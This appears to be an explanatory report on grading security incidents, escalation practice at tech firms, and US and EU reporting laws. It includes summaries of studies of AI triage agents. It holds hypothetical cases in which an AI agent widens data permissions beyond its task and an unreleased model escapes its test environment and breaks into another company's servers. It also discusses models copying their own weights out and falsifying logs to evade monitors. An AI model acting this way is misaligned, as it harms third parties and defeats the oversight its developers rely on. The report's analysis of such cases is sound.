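The final grade comes from the post-incident review, when responders no longer have to guess. PagerDuty leaves disputes about severity until then. At Google, the review may start from a draft that AI tools have filled in from timelines and chat logs. AI systems also propose updates to those timelines during the incident, so reviewers need to check the record before using it to judge the grade.

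### How grading goes wrong

Engineers often investigate quietly before declaring an incident. According to *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types*, by the monitoring software company Honeycomb, some responders want to be very sure before they set off a full response. Others think they can fix the problem quickly and would rather not bring in other departments, which slow things down at first. Waiting is reasonable if the cause is a bad software update that takes five minutes to reverse. But if the cause is an intruder, the delay gives the intruder more time, and the lawyers and security staff who would have recognized the danger haven't been brought in.

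Another mistake is to grade the symptom. In the payroll example, the support employee sees one wrong payslip and logs a minor display fault. The same thing happens with automatic alerts. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that one underlying failure can set off several monitors, each of which files its own report. Every report may look minor, and nobody grades the underlying failure unless someone connects the reports.

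Grades also have consequences for the people who set them. Some companies hold a review only above a certain severity level, and a high grade can bring scrutiny from senior managers. Grafana Labs, another maker of monitoring software, says that teams with a target for their number of serious incidents can be tempted to lower a grade or handle an incident outside public channels so that managers don't see it. Incentives can also push grades up. According to Honeycomb, an engineer facing a problem that hasn't hurt customers yet may declare a higher level to get help. Adaptive Capacity Labs notes that severe incidents help a manager who wants to hire, and concludes that severity levels are "negotiable constructs" in practice and not objective measures. It relies on its own observations at client companies and gives no counts, so its evidence shows that these pressures exist but not how often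 they change a grade.

Grading by known harm is the most important problem for security incidents. If responders have confirmed one compromised account and not yet checked the other 10,000, a grade based on the number of customers affected will reflect only that one account. Google Cloud partly avoids this by considering potential harm. Honeycomb went further and replaced severity levels with types of incident, including "isolated", "major", "security" and "time bomb", which means an internal problem that will get worse without a lot of help. The default is "ambiguous", for when things look bad but nobody is sure. After a year, most incidents were in that category, as Honeycomb had intended. But its software did not let responders change the type once an incident had started, which Honeycomb called the system's biggest hurdle.

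### Do people give the same grade?

The most direct evidence on consistency comes from severity scores for software flaws, which people assign outside of incidents. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users of CVSS, a system that scores flaws from 0 to 10, and asked each to score a small set of common flaws. They disagreed on basic questions, such as whether an attack requires a user to do something. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave a different severity rating than before.

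The scoring questions explained more of the inconsistency than the participants' experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents did. This suggests that a company would gain more from rewriting a vague definition than from retraining its staff. Of the participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful.

A detailed rubric may help people grade consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people practiced on two examples and then rated threats by answering 21 specific questions about each one. A formula derived the severity band from their answers. The bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. The study was small and the threats were hypothetical, and simple agreement looks high if most threats fall in the same band.

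Incident responders have less time and worse information than either group, so they may well be less consistent, but choosing among three to five levels is simpler than answering 21 questions. A company could test their consistency with little effort by having several of its engineers grade the same old incident reports with the original grades removed.

Studies of actual incidents at cloud companies have measured a related problem, which is whether an incident reaches the right team. Chen and colleagues examined 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype. The share of reports that engineers had to reassign at least once ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%, depending on the service, and reassignment increased the time to reach the right team about tenfold on average. By severity, the averages were:

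| Severity | Reports reassigned |
|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | 1.39% |
| 1 | 41.42% |
| 2 | 27.82% |
| 3 | 26.25% |
| 4 | 14.81% |

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the levels were right. But the delays affect grading too, since a team that doesn't own the system will struggle to judge how serious the problem is. Routing can work well when monitors detect the problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of these incidents went to the correct team on the first attempt, helped by alert titles that name the failing service.

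### AI systems as graders

Companies want AI to do some of this work because people can't read every alert. Tests so far show that AI systems can make large errors in either direction, depending on the task.

Language models tend to overestimate the severity of software flaws. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 flaw reports whose severity the software's maker and the reporter had already agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.58% of reports, whereas always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Every combination overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

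The models treated harm that could happen as harm that had happened, and they assumed the worst when information was missing. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, while a low score requires showing that no such route exists, which reports rarely do. Human responders have the same difficulty justifying a low grade.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were already old when the study was done, so current ones may be more accurate. In one example, however, a more advanced model also inferred an account takeover that the report did not claim. The correct answers are also uncertain, because the two published severity ratings disagreed for three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely.

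AI agents that investigate alerts have made the opposite error. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack. Agents could search the logs for evidence and had to escalate or dismiss each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Agents often closed an alert after a search found nothing, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

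Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides between them. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the true share of 18%. This good result comes from making alerts harder to dismiss, much as PagerDuty's rule does for people. But the test used a single scenario, and nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning websites for weaknesses, so the system might do worse on subtler attacks.

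*Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) describes an agent that followed the opposite rule, needing more evidence to raise a grade than to lower one. The agent re-graded 9,967 cloud security problems, such as misconfigured servers, that commercial tools had marked "high". It lowered 58.5% of the grades and raised 16.6%, usually after checking information that the original tool lacked, such as whether anyone could reach the server from the internet. Where the researchers could check the key fact behind a decision against the live system, the fact was correct 99.4% of the time. This didn't test whether the grades themselves were right, and the researchers work for a company that sells security software. The rule suits a long list of known weaknesses, most of which can wait, but it would be riskier for a suspected intrusion.

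A company that deploys such a system also needs to know which serious problems it misses. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that ByteDance uses to escalate its cloud customers' support tickets, including reports of system failures. In five months it processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Staff rated 472 of the escalations and judged about 81% of those appropriate. In a test on 160 tickets, the best version caught 91.2% of those that deserved escalation. But the system had already escalated all 160, so the test provides little evidence about serious problems among the roughly 18,000 tickets it left alone. To find out, ByteDance would need people to read a random sample of those tickets.

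## What the highest level sets in motion inside a company

A top-level grade brings in senior people sooner and usually requires a full review. GitLab publishes its targets for these steps in unusual detail. Its *Security Incident Severity Matrix* has four levels, from S1 to S4. A confirmed leak of sensitive data is an S1, as is an outsider's control of a highly privileged service account (one used by software rather than a person). Suspected unauthorized access to a sensitive system is an S2.

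GitLab's responders set the severity during their first assessment and cannot change it afterwards. This rule suits these definitions poorly, because many confirmed intrusions are only suspected at first.

### The first hour

Paging starts before anyone has graded the incident. Under GitLab's *Security Operations On-Call Guide*, the first page goes to the security engineer on duty in the region where it is daytime. If nobody responds, the page goes to every security engineer in that region after 15 minutes, to the region's security operations manager after 30, and to the director after 45. Engineers should acknowledge a page within 15 minutes and start assessing the problem within an hour.

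Once an engineer has graded the incident S1, GitLab's *Security Incident Communications Plan* sets out who must hear about it and from whom:

| Who | When | Who tells them | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president of security operations | Immediately at S1 | Incident or communications manager | Every 30 minutes |
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Immediately at S1 | Vice president of security operations | Every 30 minutes |
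| Other top executives | Immediately, if there is a data breach or if someone has exploited a flaw that lets them run their own code | CISO | Every 30 minutes |
| Marketing and communications directors | Immediately, if the incident is already public or the law requires an announcement, and otherwise once the impact is clear | Incident or communications manager | Continuous |
| Lawyers | If it affects enterprise customers or includes a data breach | CISO | Continuous |

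Only the first two rows depend on the grade. The lawyers and other executives join because of what happened in the incident, so a mistake in grading should not keep them out. At Salesforce, the people who join a critical incident can include the founders.

Google adapted its roles from the Incident Command System, which fire, rescue and police agencies use:

- The incident commander sets the goals and assigns the work.
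- The operations lead runs the technical investigation and repairs.
- The communications lead writes updates for executives, lawyers, regulators and the press, and keeps track of who knows what.
- The remediation lead plans the cleanup while the investigation is still going on.

Google tells commanders to stay out of the technical work and to step back if they find themselves checking logs. Google Cloud also appoints a product lead and a legal lead, who make the key decisions about how to respond. Its AI agents can suggest causes and fixes, but a person has to approve any action before it runs.

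At Microsoft, security response teams analyze the intrusion, and the engineers who run the affected service make the changes to it.

### What the top level adds

At GitLab, engineers work around the clock on even an S2 incident until they have contained it. The highest level differs in who else gets involved and how fast. GitLab's *Security Incident Response Guide* describes some of these differences.

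| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| General response | Immediate and "all-hands" | Assigned staff, with coordination across teams |
| Work around the clock until contained | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | Every 30 minutes to the vice president and CISO | "Regular", with no set interval |
| Target for a customer message | 6 hours | None given |
| Emergency call to the on-call software developers | Available | Not available |
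| Retrospective | Always | If it seems worthwhile |

The extra level mostly adds executive attention, a deadline and a guaranteed retrospective. It also gives the security team access to developers who can change the product, which matters if the responders can't stop the attack or can't predict what a fix would break. PagerDuty's scale is similar, with executives involved and a public notice issued only at SEV-1.

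Atlassian's security scale is less clear about how its top two levels differ. The scale runs from 0 to 3 and is separate from the company's three-level outage scale, according to Atlassian's *Our approach to security incident management*. A 0 is a "crisis incident with maximum impact" and a 1 is a "critical incident with very high impact", which would not help an engineer much in choosing between them.

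### The first day

Responding to a serious intrusion usually takes longer than one shift. Google recommends that nobody, including the commander, work more than 12 hours at a stretch. The commander, the operations lead, a company lawyer and a few executives might meet every two to four hours. At a handover, the outgoing commander explains what they would do over the next 12 hours if they were staying. GitLab hands over every eight hours between Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Americas, with written notes followed by a call of no more than 15 minutes.

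GitLab's six-hour target for an S1 starts when the company decides that customers need a message, not when the incident begins. Gathering facts and drafting take one to two hours. Approvers then get 30 minutes to comment and 30 more to approve the final text, and publishing takes another hour. These steps take four hours at most, which leaves about two for revisions and delays. If approvals are late, GitLab goes ahead once two of four groups (security, legal, customer success and investor relations) have agreed, so, read literally, the rule would let a message go out without the lawyers' approval.

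PagerDuty is more cautious about public statements. Its *Security Incident* checklist for responders requires the company to wait until it knows exactly what the attacker took and is sure that the breach won't happen again. PagerDuty prefers to publish within a few days. The public notice that comes with a SEV-1 is therefore much slower for an intrusion than it could be for an outage.

Microsoft promises to notify affected customers within 72 hours of officially declaring an incident. The starting point can matter as much as the number of hours. In May 2026, Grafana Labs learned of a ransom claim at 8:30 and declared an incident at 17:39, after confirming the compromise. The nine hours in between would not count toward a deadline like Microsoft's, although a legal deadline might start at a different time.

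### When an attacker may be watching

Engineers normally fix an outage before investigating its cause. If a software update breaks a service at Google, an engineer may reverse the update immediately and work out afterwards what was wrong with it. GitLab tracks the share of outages that its engineers mitigate within 30 minutes, according to its *Incident Management*.

This approach is risky in an intrusion, because the attacker can respond to what the engineers do. If a bad update exposed the payslips at the payroll company, the engineer should reverse it. But if an intruder removed the permission check, restoring it would protect the payslips and also alert the intruder, who might have other ways in. Google therefore wants a full investigation before responders start fixing things.

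PagerDuty gives nearly the opposite advice, telling responders to stop an attack as quickly as they can by any means necessary, including turning off a data center. The two companies are closer than they sound, because Google makes an exception for an imminent and clearly identifiable risk and usually leaves such drastic decisions to executives. The choice depends on whether the attacker could do more harm in the next few hours than the company would suffer by revealing to the attacker what it knows. A company should cut off someone who is copying customer records. It may learn more by watching someone who has spent a week reading internal documents, though the intruder might move on to something worse.

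Companies also keep security incidents more secret than outages. Once Atlassian has confirmed an outage, telling customers and employees becomes a top priority. During a security incident, PagerDuty gives the response a meaningless codename, such as "sapphire-unicorn", and tells nobody outside the response team until forensic work has ruled out an attack by an insider. Google advises responders to meet in person where possible. If they don't know how far an intruder has got, they may need new laptops and a separate cloud system to talk to each other.

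Restricting who knows about an incident slows the work, since fewer people can help and each must be told what to keep confidential. It can also start rumors. Google warns that employees who know only vaguely about an incident tend to guess at the rest, and their guesses may spread outside the company.

Lawyers affect how responders write things down. In a US lawsuit, a company can withhold some confidential communications with its lawyers and some documents it prepared because it expected litigation. PagerDuty has responders label emails and chat topics "Attorney Work Project", presumably a version of the legal term "attorney work product". The label itself doesn't protect a document, because a court will look at why someone wrote it. The other side may well be able to obtain an engineer's routine status update whatever its subject line, so the update should stick to facts.

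### Restoring service and keeping evidence

Wiping a machine and rebuilding it is often the surest way to get a clean service running again, but it erases the record of what the attacker did. The company may then be unable to tell which customers' data the attacker took. PagerDuty tells responders to shut down affected machines without deleting them, copy the disks, and store read-only copies somewhere else. Shutting down a machine still erases anything held only in its memory.

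If an administrator logs in to a compromised server to collect evidence, the attacker may be able to steal the administrator's password. Google therefore installs forensic tools on every machine in advance, so that investigators can collect evidence remotely without exposing their accounts.

Attackers also destroy evidence. In August 2025, a thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases from its Salesforce account and deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

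Product and security teams can disagree without realizing it about when to restore a service. In an example from Google, everyone agrees to restore the service once the attack is "mitigated". The product team may think deleting the attacker's tools is enough, while the security team is still waiting for an investigation to show that the attacker can't return.

GitLab has decided in advance that its security team will revoke leaked passwords and keys immediately, even if the team doesn't yet know which services will stop working. This makes sense because anyone who finds a leaked key can use it, while the owner of a broken service can get a new key.

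### The first weeks

Companies often hire an outside forensic firm for a serious incident. Atlassian keeps a security consultancy on retainer for extra staff, skills it lacks, and an independent opinion. After finishing its own investigation of the May incident, which found no unauthorized access to customer production systems, Grafana Labs (2026) hired the security firm Mandiant for an additional audit, mainly as a check.

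This help may be harder to get than it used to be. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report that some organizations seeking emergency help with breaches were turned away. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells such services, warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. A company without a contract could lose days looking for a firm.

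Companies publish much less about how they brief their boards. GitLab's list of people to contact includes executives and investor relations but not directors. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends that security leaders be ready to explain what happened and when, whether they have contained the threat, and what they are changing. It also recommends supporting these answers with a timeline and a record of decisions, because verbal reassurance won't hold up in a later review. Directors will also want to know about the company's exposure to regulators, which engineers can't assess alone.

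The last step is the post-incident review. GitLab reviews every incident but guarantees a retrospective only for S1s, to discuss more broadly how to prevent a recurrence. Microsoft does a full post-mortem only for selected incidents, especially those that affect customers or involve a data breach. Atlassian looks for lessons after every incident. Google suggests assigning someone to start the review during the investigation, if there are enough people.

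### Cloudflare's intrusion of November 2023

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, has published an unusually full timeline of a serious intrusion. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by the Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, does not give the intrusion a severity number. It would probably be an S1 at GitLab, because the intruder controlled a service account with administrator rights. The intrusion began with a breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. All times are in UTC.

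| Date | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 18 | | Attackers obtain Cloudflare credentials through Okta. Cloudflare later replaces thousands of them but misses four. |
| November 15 | 16:28 | The intruder gets into Cloudflare's internal wiki and its Jira ticketing system |
| November 16 | 14:36 | The intruder creates an account that looks like an ordinary employee's |
| November 22 | 14:18 | The intruder installs Sliver, a remote-control tool, and over the next day views 120 code repositories |
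| November 23 | 16:00 | An automatic alert reaches the security team, two minutes after the intruder changes an account's permissions |
| | 16:12 | The team starts investigating |
| | 16:35 | It disables the stolen service account |
| | 17:23 | It finds and disables the fake employee account |
| | 17:43 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| November 24 | 10:44 | The intruder's last known activity |
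| | 11:59 | Cloudflare removes Sliver |
| November 26 | | Cloudflare brings in the forensic firm CrowdStrike |
| November 27 | | "Code Red" begins |
| January 5 | | The immediate Code Red effort ends |

The security team disabled both accounts before anyone declared an incident. That was probably the right choice, but a company that measures its response from the declaration would leave out the hour and three-quarters before it, which was the most important part.

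The timeline also partly supports Google's warning about acting too soon. The intruder was still active 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the first account, because Sliver provided another way in. But the intruder lost an account that had just gained further administrator rights, and Cloudflare found no sign of retaliation. Google's concern about secrecy also looks justified, since the intruder had viewed tickets about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

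During Code Red, much of Cloudflare's technical staff, including many people from outside the security team, worked on a single project for nearly six weeks. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. The intruder had also failed to get into equipment at a new data center in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent that equipment back to its manufacturers and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong.

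This project took priority even over recovery from a major outage. Cloudflare was already in a "Code Orange" after a data center lost power on November 2. *Major data center power failure (again)* explains that a Code Orange lets the person in charge assign any engineer to the most important work, unless there is a higher-ranking Code Red. Moving engineers delays routine work, but it isn't a formal change freeze, in which a company stops all non-essential updates to its systems. Neither PagerDuty's security checklist nor GitLab's response guide includes an automatic freeze. A freeze would make an intruder's changes easier to spot, but announcing it across the company could also alert the intruder.

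The known harm was small for such a large response, and a grade based on it alone would have been low. The intruder opened 36 of about two million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, and may have taken 76 code repositories. Cloudflare found no effect on customer data or systems. Prince and colleagues were more worried about what the intruder might do next, because they believed the intruder worked for a government and wanted lasting access to Cloudflare's global network. CrowdStrike's investigation found nothing that Cloudflare had missed, so some of the work may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in November.

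The review traced the intrusion to the four credentials, which Cloudflare had left in place because it mistakenly believed they were unused. The company replaced its production credentials and physically separated its test and staging systems. It continued working on credential management, software hardening and additional alerts after January. Prince and colleagues report no changes to how Cloudflare declares or commands incidents.

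The 2025 theft of Cloudflare's support cases also began with a stolen credential, which belonged to a supplier's chatbot. Cloudflare put its security, legal, communications and business leaders under one command and notified customers ten days after it first heard of the problem. It then began weekly replacement of the credentials for services connected to its Salesforce account.

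## When an incident must be reported outside the company

Companies define their own severity levels, and the main US and EU reporting laws do not refer to them. Each law has its own trigger, such as a risk to the people whose data leaked or an effect on investors. A company can therefore have three days to notify a regulator about an incident it graded SEV-4, even if it did not have to report another it graded SEV-1.

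Suppose the payroll company's whole service goes down for 15 minutes on a quiet Sunday. Atlassian's definition makes this a SEV 1, but probably no law requires a report if the outage exposed no data and cost customers little. Then suppose someone in the company's European office mistakenly emails a customer a spreadsheet of 40 colleagues' salaries and sick leave. The engineers have nothing to fix and might log it as a SEV-4, but the company would probably have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours because the customer has the employees' health information.

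PagerDuty's scale pairs SEV-1 with a public notice, but this is a policy that companies can change. A contract could make notice mandatory at a given severity level, for example if a company promised to notify a customer of every SEV-1.

The grade can still affect whether a company meets its legal deadlines, because it influences who hears about the incident. If lawyers join only at SEV-1, the deadline for reporting the emailed spreadsheet could pass before anyone who knows about the deadline gets involved. GitLab's communications plan avoids this by making a data breach itself a reason to call the lawyers.

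### Security and privacy laws

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (companies listed in the US) | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges to be material | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material | In force since December 2023 |
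| GDPR, Article 33 (EU) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | In force since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 34 (EU) | A personal data breach that is likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay | In force since May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 23 (EU) | A significant incident at a company in a covered sector | National authority or incident response team | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and a final report a month after that | Countries had until October 2024 to pass national laws, and many were late |
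| CIRCIA rule (US critical infrastructure) | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred, or 24 hours after it pays | Not yet in force |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. The same leak could be material for a small company and immaterial for a very large one. A company has four business days to report an incident, starting when it decides the incident is material. To keep companies from delaying the report by delaying that decision, the SEC requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General can allow a later report if publishing it would endanger national security or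 public safety.

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers any "unauthorized occurrence" on a company's systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said this includes accidents, such as a company exposing its own customers' data. An AI agent that leaks data can therefore cause a reportable incident even without an attacker.

Under GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. The failure can have any cause, including an accident. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and got access to personal data. Spain's data protection agency is investigating the breach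 under a law that predates such agents.

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, but declaring an incident or choosing a severity level does not legally change when the 72 hours start. The company can send what it knows and add details later. If it decides that a breach does not need reporting, it still has to keep a record, which the authority can inspect.

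A company that handles data on behalf of others has a different duty, which is to tell them about a leak without undue delay. The payroll company holds payslips for its customers, so it would have to tell them, and each customer would then have its own 72 hours to notify the authority.

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive covering sectors such as energy, health care, cloud computing and social networks, requires companies to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. A 2024 regulation sets more exact thresholds for some digital services, such as a cloud service being completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. NIS2 and the companies' own severity scales overlap most on outages like this, but the 30-minute threshold is set by law and engineers have no discretion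 over it.

In the US, most critical infrastructure companies don't yet have to report incidents to CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed its reporting rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though other organizations can do so voluntarily.

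A single incident can trigger several of these laws. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single online portal for EU incident reports. The same proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

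### AI laws and the EU's postponed dates

Laws written for AI require reports in narrower circumstances. Most apply only to unusually serious harm or to the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponed in practice to December 2027 and August 2028 |
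| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
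| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
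- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. An ordinary coding agent is not in this category. The deadlines are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm.

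The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The delays are 16 months and a year, respectively. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it should have no practical effect until those duties apply.

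The amendments left in place the separate duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. The code of practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and it turns "undue delay" into numbers. The deadline for the first report is:

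- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including the theft of its weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it reports incidents without undue delay.

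The five-day category makes the code the AI rule closest to an ordinary security law. California's SB 53 is much narrower. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
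- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior don't count.

Only the fourth kind can apply when no harm has occurred. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law but kept a shorter reporting deadline.

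None of the AI reports in the table goes to the public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for NIST's May workshop, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry association of AI developers that would have to meet those deadlines, so its members have an interest in longer ones. Staged reports partly address this concern, because a company can send an early notice with only the known facts. The Forum also warns against assuming that a reporting mandate gives anyone the ability to respond, which is a fair point about any of these laws.

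A common format would make it easier to file several reports. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a list of data fields for AI incident reports, with a target date of October 2027. The draft has 36 fields, based on 29 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But it does not specify when to report, who should report or to whom, according to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The laws differ most on these points.

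### If an agent exposes data only to employees

In a variation on the scoring example, an AI agent changed the social network's permissions while fixing something else. Of the two million users whose records employees could open, 1.2 million live in the EU. Logs show that 12 employees opened records and nobody copied any. The company is listed in New York and grades the incident SEV-1.

| Law | Report required? | Why |
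|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Probably not | The leak is a cybersecurity incident, but investors in a large company would probably not care much about it |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Arguable | The employees had unauthorized access, but the risk to users may be low |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Probably not | The risk to users does not look high |
| NIS2 | Probably | The leak affected more than a million EU users |
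| CIRCIA rule | No | It is not in force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | A coding agent is not a high-risk system |
| Code of practice | Probably not | The harm is unlikely to be serious enough |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The leak caused no injury or major property damage, and the agent did not deceive anyone |

Under GDPR, the company would have to judge how likely the 12 employees are to misuse what they saw. They have signed confidentiality agreements, and the company can question and discipline them. If the records contained only names and email addresses, the company could reasonably conclude that the risk was low. If the records contained private messages or health information, it should notify the authority, and perhaps the users too. In either case, it has to document the incident.

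NIS2 may well require a report even if GDPR doesn't. Under the 2024 regulation, an incident at a social network is significant if a compromise of data affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The company could argue that exposing data to its own staff affected no one. It would have only 24 hours to decide whether to rely on that argument, so sending the early warning is safer.

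US state law is more lenient. California's breach notification law, for example, exempts personal information that an employee acquires in good faith for the company's purposes, as long as nobody misuses it or discloses it further. That would probably cover an engineer who opened a record while working on the tool, but it would not cover one who looked up an ex-partner.

The public might never hear of this SEV-1, though a regulator could learn of it in confidence. Who hears of it would be much the same if an engineer had made the change instead of the agent.

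### If an agent enters another company's system

In another invented case, an AI developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. On Monday, the model gets out of its test environment, breaks into the payroll company's servers and reads payslips. Nobody told it to. The developer notices at 10:00 on Thursday and tells the payroll company at 16:00 on Friday.

The payroll company now has an ordinary intrusion, and its duties don't depend on whether the intruder was a person. It has to tell the customers whose employees' payslips the agent read. Suppose that the agent also read the payroll company's own staff records, that NIS2 covers the company, and that its executives decide on Tuesday that the incident is material. The deadlines would be:

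| Who reports | Report | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | NIS2 early warning | Friday, 16:00 | Saturday, 16:00 |
| Payroll company | GDPR notice about its own staff, and the fuller NIS2 notification | Friday, 16:00 | Monday, 16:00 |
| AI developer | First report to the AI Office, if the code applies | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Payroll company | Form 8-K | Tuesday, when it decides the incident is material | The following Monday |

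The payroll company has three reporting deadlines, two of which fall by Monday afternoon. It knows little about what happened because the developer has the best logs. It didn't know about the intrusion for four days, so it could not have reported sooner.

The developer's duties are much less certain, even though its agent caused the incident. The SEC's definition covers a company's own systems and the information on them, but this incident harmed someone else's. The agent's escape from the test environment might count as a cybersecurity incident at the developer, but the developer would have to report it to the SEC only if it were material. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. However, the AI Act regulates models on the EU market, so the developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model.

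SB 53 probably doesn't require a report either. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the agent got out through a misconfigured server, it did not necessarily deceive anyone. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had used deception, for instance by falsifying its activity logs to hide from the people monitoring it, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same would probably be true under the RAISE Act once it is in force.

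None of the laws in the two tables clearly requires the developer to tell the payroll company. The developer has other reasons to do so, including the threat of a lawsuit, but it could spend time talking to its lawyers first.

### The voluntary US practices

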